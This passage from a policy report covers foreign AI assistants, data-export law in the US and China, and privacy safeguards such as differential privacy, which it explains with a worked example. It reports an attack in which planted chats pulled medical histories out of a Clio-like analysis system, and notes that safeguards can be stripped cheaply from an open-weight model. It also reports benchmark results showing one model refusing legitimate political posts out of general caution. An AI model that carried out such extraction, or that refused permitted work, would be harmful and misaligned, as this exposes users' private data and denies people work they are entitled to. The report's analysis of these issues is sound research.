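| Who must comply | Any American person or company | Data brokers |
| Countries | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Venezuela | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea |
| Private communications | Not a protected kind of data | Protected |
| Volume threshold | Usually 100 to 100,000 people | None |
| Data without names | Covered | Covered only if someone could reasonably link it to a person |
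| Resale through a third country | Covered | Not expressly covered |
| Enforcer | Justice Department | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |

The two laws overlap, but neither covers some sales of chat data. If the operator of an American AI assistant sold users' political conversations, without identifiers, to a Chinese company, PADFAA would not apply because the operator had collected the conversations itself, and the Data Security Program would not apply because political conversations are not among the six kinds of data it covers.

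In February 2026 the FTC sent warning letters to 13 data brokers about their duties under PADFAA. Each violation can carry a penalty of more than $50,000, but a warning letter is neither a penalty nor a finding that the company broke the law. The Department of Justice's *Data Security* web page, which covers the other regime, lists guidance and deadlines but no penalties or prosecutions, though it might not list them even if there were some. So it is hard to tell how much either law has changed what brokers do.

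The Data Security Program also creates legal risks for online advertisers that use tracking code, according to *China Focused Bulk Data Rule Sparks New Risk for Pixel Tracking*. The article also reports that state attorneys general have sued Chinese firms under consumer protection and privacy laws. Those laws may be more useful against an AI assistant because they can apply to a company that collects data from its own users.

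### Three examples

| | Data Security Program | PADFAA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A broker sells 12,000 Americans' health records to a Chinese laboratory | Banned | Banned if the records are linkable to individuals |
| An American shop sends 12,000 customers' order histories to a customer-service assistant hosted in China | Allowed only under CISA's security requirements | Not covered |
| An American types her political views into a Chinese app | Not covered | Not covered |

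Both laws handle the broker's case best. If the broker sold only 8,000 records, the sale would fall below the Justice Department's threshold for health data, but PADFAA would still ban it. If the records included genome data, the department's threshold would be 100 people.

The shop has a vendor agreement with the assistant's operator, and order histories count as financial data, so the shop would have to keep the operator from reading them in identifiable form. But an assistant usually needs to see an order to answer a question about it. The shop could replace customers' names and addresses with codes before sending anything, if this met CISA's requirements. The department expects the requirements to make a service impossible only in rare cases. The shop could also avoid the rule by running a Chinese open-weight model on an American server.

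A shop with 9,000 customers would not have to do any of this. If 1,000 separately owned shops of that size used the same Chinese assistant, the assistant's operator could receive the order histories of up to nine million customers without any shop reaching the threshold.

The woman using the Chinese app is the case most like the feared modeling of a population. A foreign operator needs many users like her to build such a model, and American data-export law does not stop any of them from giving it their data.

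### Commerce's powers over foreign technology

The Commerce Department can stop a foreign assistant more directly. Under a 2019 executive order, it can prohibit transactions in information technology and services from a "foreign adversary" if they pose an unacceptable risk to national security. The order applies to the service itself, whether the operator collects data directly or buys it. In June 2024 Commerce used this power to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. In January 2025 it issued rules against Chinese and Russian software in internet-connected cars.

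The Justice Department describes its security requirements as a minimum, which leaves the Commerce Department free to ban a vendor or a whole class of technology. Commerce is not known to have banned an AI assistant in this way.

A ban might not survive in court, because Commerce's power rests on the same 1977 law and has the same exceptions for personal communications and informational materials. In 2020 federal judges blocked Commerce's first attempt to ban TikTok, partly because of those exceptions, and the later ban required an act of Congress. The exceptions are a bigger obstacle to banning a chatbot than to banning antivirus software, because almost everything a chatbot produces is speech. The government would probably argue that it was regulating data collection rather than speech, and a court might accept that, but the outcome is hard to predict.

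### China's controls on outbound data

China regulates outbound data more broadly than the United States, and its rules apply whatever the destination. Its data security and privacy laws of 2021 give the main role to the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Under thresholds from March 2024, most companies must pass a government security review before sending personal data abroad on more than a million people in a year, or sensitive data on more than 10,000. Sensitive data includes health, religion, finances and movements. Smaller transfers may require a certificate or a standard contract filed with the regulator. Transfers for everyday needs, such as booking a hotel, are exempt.

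China requires a review before a company can export any amount of "important data", meaning data that could endanger national security, the economy or social stability if it leaked. This category isn't limited to information about identifiable people, so officials could plausibly apply it to a population model, whereas the American rule covers particular kinds of personal records.

China's rules also cover data that foreign companies collect directly from people in China. The privacy law applies to foreign companies that offer services there, and the regulator's 2024 guidance treats their processing of that data abroad as an outbound transfer. If a foreign company endangers national security, the regulator can put it on a list that limits or bars its receipt of Chinese personal data. These rules matter little for the leading American assistants, which have few users in mainland China.

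In July 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China fined the ride-hailing company DiDi 8.03 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, a year after it listed in New York. Most of the published charges concerned excessive data collection within China. The regulator also alleged serious threats to national security but didn't publish the details.

China's rules on sending personal data abroad make it harder for foreign states to study the Chinese population, but they give people in China little protection from their own government.

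### A licence to ask Chinese people questions

Unlike the American rules, China's also restrict foreign opinion research. Under measures that the National Bureau of Statistics issued in 2004, foreign organisations may not conduct market or social surveys in China themselves. They must go through a licensed Chinese organisation, and each social survey also needs official approval. The measures apply to surveys that foreigners commission or fund, and to those whose results will go abroad.

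Under such a system, Chilean officials would have examined Project Camelot before its researchers began asking questions, and the project might never have reached Chile's universities.

The 2004 measures define a social survey as collecting and analysing information about society through questionnaires, interviews, observation "or other methods". Read literally, this definition could cover a foreign company that analyses Chinese users' chats to find out what they think. It would more clearly cover an assistant that interviews its users, as Claude has done elsewhere.

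The United States has no comparable licence, and the First Amendment would make one very hard to defend. A Chinese university can commission a poll of Americans or download the General Social Survey, as the Tsinghua researchers did for their simulation. These sources may be more useful for modelling American opinion than anything a data broker sells, because they contain what people said about politics and come from carefully chosen samples.

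China's approach does serious harm because it also obstructs foreign scholars who are not trying to influence anyone. It leaves outsiders with less independent evidence about what Chinese people think and gives Chinese citizens fewer chances to express their views.

### The proposed limits on exporting AI models

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

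The ban would include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. As in the American chatbot example, the government is treating a model as something that may contain its training data. The Chinese version is broader in one respect, because it does not appear to depend on whether the model can reproduce that data.

China's proposed export restrictions could apply to models with at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) or with certain world-leading capabilities. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max among the Chinese models above that size. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic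 technologies* (2026).

China's commerce ministry said the changes were meant partly to prevent misuse, such as AI-written malware, and were not aimed at any country. But AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes them as part of China's competition with the United States. Chinese officials had reportedly talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies earlier in the year about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

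The draft would not restrict foreigners' use of Chinese models through apps, websites or developer interfaces. It would cover deploying a restricted model abroad, although AsiaOne reports that open-source exports and Chinese companies' own overseas computing centres would get simplified licences. A bank in Brazil that wanted to run a restricted model on its own servers might therefore have to wait for Chinese approval, but it could use the same model online immediately, which would send its customers' questions to the Chinese operator. Nothing suggests that Beijing designed the draft to collect foreigners' data, but it would add paperwork to a way of using the models that keeps that data in the users' own country, while leaving online use unrestricted.

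## Proposed safeguards

People have proposed safeguards for all four steps (collection, state access, modelling and use), but most do more to protect individuals from profiling than to stop anyone from modelling a population.

### Giving the operator less

Operators could delete chats sooner. The GDPR already requires companies to keep personal data no longer than necessary for their stated purpose. If an operator deletes chats after 30 days, an agency that demands a railway engineer's records in December can't get the blood test he pasted in January. But companies have a reason to keep old chats, because they help train new models. In August 2025 Anthropic extended its retention period from 30 days to five years for users who allow training on their chats. Courts can also override a deletion policy. For several months in 2025, an American court made OpenAI keep even chats that users had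 deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by publishers.

Deleting chats early does little to prevent population modelling. An operator could, for example, count each region's questions about conscription, delete the chats at midnight, and keep the counts.

A stronger measure is to run the assistant on the user's own device. Apple does this for some AI features on its phones, and anyone can do it with an open-weight model. At the Foundation for Defense of Democracies panel *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), Jamil Jaffer of George Mason University doubted that people who run DeepSeek's model at home can be sure no data leaves the computer. The weights can't send data, but the program that runs them might. Users can prevent this by cutting off the program's internet access.

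The size of the best models is a bigger obstacle. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, a model with two trillion parameters needs a terabyte of memory. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory can run a model with about 20 billion parameters, a hundredth of the size. The engineer would get a weaker assistant, and if he let it search the web, his searches would still go to a search engine.

Governments could also extend data-export law to foreign services that collect data directly from users, which the US Justice Department has said it would consider. An operator with health details on more than 10,000 Americans might then have to store that data where its own government couldn't reach it, or stop serving Americans. The main objection is that officials would be regulating what adults choose to tell a website. Congress would also probably have to pass a new law to allow the change.

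### Keeping chats from a government

Hosting data locally doesn't help much if a foreign company still controls it. One safeguard is to have a domestic company control access instead. Deutsche Telekom (2015) announced in November that its subsidiary T-Systems would act as "data trustee" for Microsoft's cloud services in Germany, controlling all access to customers' data in two German data centres. Microsoft would then be unable to open the files if it received an American order for them.

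Directions on Microsoft (2015), a firm of independent analysts, warned that no American or European court had tested the arrangement. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers, as MSPoweruser's *Microsoft is discontinuing the German data trustee model* reported, and has since closed the service, so the arrangement had little chance to be tested. Nextcloud's *Microsoft and Telekom no longer offer cloud storage under German jurisdiction* relays the newspaper Handelsblatt's verdict that the service was overpriced, slow and unpopular. Nextcloud sells a competing product, but it fairly pointed out that a government might force Microsoft to put a back door in the software, which the trustee didn't write. American officials had a similar worry about Project Texas.

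For an AI assistant, the trustee would have to run the model as well as store the chats, because the model reads everything users type. The trustee would also have to obey its own government, so a French trustee would make the engineer's chats harder for the US government to get but easier for the French government.

Encryption could keep the chats from both the operator and the trustee. Messaging apps encrypt a message so that only the recipient can read it, but here the recipient is a program on the operator's server. Computing on data without decrypting it is possible but has so far been far too slow for large models. Apple and Meta instead use sealed hardware for some of their AI services. The chat stays encrypted until it reaches a protected part of the server, designed to keep out even the company's own staff. Before sending anything, the user's device checks that the server is running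 a version of the software that outsiders can inspect.

Sealed hardware is weakest against someone who can physically open the server, as an operator acting on a state's orders can. In October 2025, researchers showed that equipment costing less than $1,000 could extract secret keys from protected systems built on Intel and AMD chips.

Encryption makes misuse harder to find. OpenAI would probably have missed the Chinese covert operation it exposed in February 2026 if it had been unable to read users' chats.

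A more modest proposal is for operators to publish how many government requests they receive, as Google has done since 2010 and OpenAI now does. The counts show whether demands are rising, but American law allows companies to report national security requests only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 499. If DeepSeek reported zero requests, that would mean little, given its duty of secrecy. The counts also do not show how much data operators handed over, and a single order in the copyright case covered 20 million chats.

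### What differential privacy hides

Companies that study their users' chats often rely on filters to protect privacy. Anthropic's Clio, for example, removes names and discards small groups. *CLIOPATRA* reports an attack on the researchers' own copy of Clio, in which planted chats extracted the medical histories of invented patients from up to 65% of the targeted chats. Anthropic has since reported that outside testers could not identify any users through its system. The *CLIOPATRA* researchers replied that those tests had assumed too weak an attacker.

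Differential privacy replaces such filters with a mathematical guarantee. Let M be a program that analyses a data set and adds some randomness to its results. Let D and D′ be two data sets that differ only in one person's data. M is differentially private if, for any such pair and any set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S]

In differential privacy, ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. Nanayakkara and Hullman (2024) explain in *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* that if ε is 0.1, any result is at most about 1.1 times as likely with a person's data as without it. A smaller ε gives each person more protection but requires more noise in the results.

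*Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) introduces differential privacy with a survey method from 1965. Suppose an assistant asks 10,000 users whether they would refuse to serve in the army if drafted. Each user secretly flips a coin. On tails, they answer truthfully. On heads, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. The probability of a "yes" is therefore three-quarters for someone who would refuse and one-quarter for someone who would serve. The first probability is three times the second, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

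If 3,000 of 10,000 users would refuse, the expected number of "yes" answers is ¾ × 3,000 + ¼ × 7,000, or 4,000. An analyst who sees 40% "yes" answers can find the true share, p, by solving 0.40 = 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p), which gives 30%.

The method protects each user because a "yes" raises the chance that a particular person would refuse only from 30% to 56%, and that person can always say the coin determined the answer. The analyst can still estimate the overall figure, with a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points instead of the 0.9 from direct answers. With a million users, the margin would be 0.2 points.

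Differential privacy doesn't hide facts about a group, such as that 30% of its members would refuse to serve in the military, even though a foreign army would be very interested to know this. Its designers never meant it to. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a set of slides by Near, Darais and colleagues on guidelines from NIST, the US standards institute, defines a privacy-preserving analysis partly as one that reveals useful information about the population. Fioretto and colleagues give the example of a smoker who takes part in a study that finds smoking causes cancer. His insurer may then raise his premiums, but it would have done so even if he had stayed out of the study. Differential privacy protects him only from harm that comes from including his own data.

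Google has already applied the method to chats. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a differentially private counterpart to Clio. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images. The researchers kept ε at or below 0.04, so one conversation could change the probability of any result by only about 4%. None of them read any prompts, but they still found more than 800 groups of similar requests, from viral trends to shop displays and building designs. The same method could group questions about fuel shortages.

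The guarantee also weakens for larger groups. If one person has a guarantee of ε, a group of k people has one of kε, according to *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020). At an ε of 0.04, a family of four could change a result's probability by up to 17%. For 100 people, the limit is a factor of about 55, which offers little protection.

An analyst can also use the population model to make guesses about individuals. *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (2010) reports that a model built under differential privacy could predict private information about people who had contributed no data, because they resembled those who had. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) points out that advertisers can similarly apply what they learn about an audience to each person on their mailing list.

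The protection also depends on who adds the noise. In Google's system, the company adds it to the summaries but still holds the original conversations, and a government that obtained those could ignore the summaries. In the coin-flip survey, users add the noise themselves, so the operator never has their true answers. That works for a yes-or-no question, but an assistant can't explain blood test results if the user has randomly changed the numbers.

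*An operational architecture for privacy-by-design in public service applications* (2020) argues, citing Cambridge Analytica, that data protection should cover sensitive facts about whole communities as well as about individuals. This is hard to do by adding noise to data, because noise that hid a country's mood from a foreign state would also hide it from the country's own doctors and economists.

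The alternative is to regulate the models. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias et al., 2026) proposes rules for high-risk systems that simulate a particular person's mind, including limits on their purpose, independent review and the retirement of old models. Its definition of such systems excludes models that represent only a population average. Reviewers would also be unable to inspect a model that an intelligence agency built in secret.

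### European limits on targeting and manipulation

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, is meant to prevent harmful uses of personal data. Online advertisers may use personal data to target political messages only if they collected it from the person concerned and that person separately agreed to this use. They may not profile people using sensitive data such as religion, ethnicity or political opinions. The regulation also bans political advertising by sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before an election.

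An AI assistant's operator would easily meet the condition that it collect the data directly, but it would still need each user's consent. The regulation should deter parties and companies that advertise openly, but an influence operation that runs fake accounts already hides who pays for its messages and is unlikely to ask for consent. The rules also burden ordinary politics, because Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU rather than comply. This probably hurts new parties more than well-known ones.

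The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. This could cover an assistant that secretly argues for a foreign state's policies. A violation would be hard to prove, though, because the law requires both that the system seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and that it be likely to cause significant harm. A slanted assistant might shift each voter's opinion only slightly, as in the eight-week American experiment, and no single voter could show that this had harmed them.

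### Testing assistants for slant

Regulators and voters can respond to slanted answers only if someone detects them. At the FDD panel, Joseph Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, described a test in which his team asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the war in Ukraine in five languages. About one in five queries returned citations of Russian state media, and the share rose when the question was biased. Bodnar wants AI companies to run such tests continually, publish the results, and label state media or rank it lower. He also wants them to work with outside researchers to keep a shared list of propaganda sites, because new sites appear every day.

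The results depend on what the testers count as propaganda. Leah Siskind of FDD reported that 52% of answers about three international conflicts cited "state-aligned propaganda". Her definition includes the Qatari broadcaster Al Jazeera, by far the most cited source on many of the issues, so someone who considers it a normal news organisation would get a much lower figure. Jaffer was happy for companies to rank Russian state media lower but opposed any law requiring labels, arguing that customers would abandon assistants they didn't trust.

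A test with new accounts would miss an operator that slants its answers only for certain users, such as soldiers or undecided voters. Testers would need accounts with realistic chat histories. Ideally, they would also measure how much the answers change people's opinions, as the UK AI Security Institute's experiments did.

### Refusing to help propagandists

AI companies can train their models to refuse requests for propaganda. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models refuse, using 50 new claims each week from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed sources. It asks 17 models, in four different wordings, for social media posts promoting each claim, and another model judges whether the reply spreads the claim. As controls, it also requests posts on uncontroversial political facts and on well-documented facts that the Chinese government dislikes.

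| Share of requests that produced the post | State-backed claims | Uncontroversial facts | Facts critical of China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 70% | 55% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| Ministral 14B | 91% | 96% | 98% |

The controls show that a low score in the first column can have different causes. Claude Haiku appears safe partly because it is cautious about political posts in general, which also affects legitimate users. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, wrote few of the state-backed posts but also blocked many true statements about China. Ministral, from the French company Mistral, wrote almost anything it was asked to.

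The benchmark uses only English and measures whether a model will write a post, not whether the post would persuade anyone. It also doesn't test requests to profile people or simulate a population. More importantly, a state can choose which model it uses. The House Homeland Security Committee warned that anyone could strip the safeguards from the Chinese company Zhipu's latest open-weight model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Refusals therefore mostly stop careless or poorly funded operators.

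Companies could catch more operations by sharing evidence, since one might see an operation's drafts, another its fake accounts and a third its payments. The committee recommends sharing threat information, and OpenAI already publishes reports on the operations it finds. But published reports can teach operators how to avoid detection, and passing users' chats to a government as evidence would give a state another way to obtain them.

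### Domestic models and bans

A country could avoid foreign operators by building its own assistant. France, India and South Korea are all supporting domestic developers, and the House committee wants an American alternative to cheap Chinese open-weight models. A domestic assistant keeps chats away from foreign companies if people use it and it doesn't run on a foreign company's cloud. But it also makes it easier for the country's own government to demand those chats, which could leave people in an authoritarian state such as Belarus worse off than if they used a foreign service.

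Banning a foreign assistant reduces collection quickly, but the United States has mostly avoided bans. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a mixture of technical defences, limits on government purchases and support for domestic competitors. In November, officials were considering requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. According to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), they hoped to discourage this use without restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

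The concern about retaliation from Beijing is reasonable. China already blocks the leading American AI assistants, so it would probably retaliate in another area, such as by restricting rare earth exports, as it did during the 2025 tariff dispute.

Bans also limit what people can read. In 1965 the US Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office in writing to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The court avoided this issue in its TikTok ruling by relying on concerns about data collection. A government that banned an assistant because of its answers would find the issue harder to avoid, and authoritarian governments could cite the ban to justify their own bans.

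A ban on DeepSeek would hurt poorer countries most, because the app is free. Where paid assistants are the only alternative, a typical subscription of $20 a month would take almost a quarter of an annual income of $1,000. A government can reduce this cost by banning only the hosted app and letting local companies run the open-weight model, if they can afford the servers.

### General privacy law or rules for named countries

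Many privacy advocates would rather regulate all companies than single out Chinese ones. A general law would limit what American brokers and AI companies can collect, leaving less for any foreign state to buy or steal, and would protect people from misuse at home. Rules aimed at China do neither, and passing them may reduce the pressure for a broader law. In April 2024 Congress passed the TikTok law and the data-broker act, but a general privacy bill proposed that month failed. In June 2026, Security Boulevard's *Hey Rocky, Watch Me Pull a Rabbit Out of My Hat* noted that the United States still had no general privacy law.

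House Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act, the latest attempt at a national privacy law, in April 2026. It would let people see, correct and delete their data and opt out of its sale, according to Mayer Brown's *House Republicans Introduce Secure Data Act* (2026). Companies could collect only what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for purposes they have disclosed, according to Workforce Bulletin's *One Nation, One Privacy Law*. They would also have to disclose any data they process in, or sell to, China, Russia or other foreign adversaries.

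The bill's limit on collection may be weak, because a company that lists "improving our models" among its purposes could argue that it needs almost every chat. The bill would also override state privacy laws, including 21 comprehensive ones, according to the legal alert *SECURE Data Act* (2026). Californians, for example, could have less protection than they do now.

The best argument for country-specific rules is that a general law depends on companies obeying it. DeepSeek could sincerely promise to collect only what it needs and still receive a secret order from Beijing. Even a strict law would also let an assistant collect sensitive data that it needs for a task, such as a blood test that a user asks it to explain. And a regulator has little power over a company with no local office, as Italy found when DeepSeek replied that European law did not apply to it.

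General limits on data transfers can work together with rules that name specific countries. The GDPR binds every company that serves Europeans and limits transfers abroad without listing hostile countries, so European courts could apply the same test to the United States that regulators now apply to China. This seems fairer than naming countries and still accounts for the danger from foreign governments, but it leads to years of litigation.

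Neither kind of law does much to limit population models that contain no names. The GDPR does not cover anonymous statistics, and the American export rule has much the same gap.
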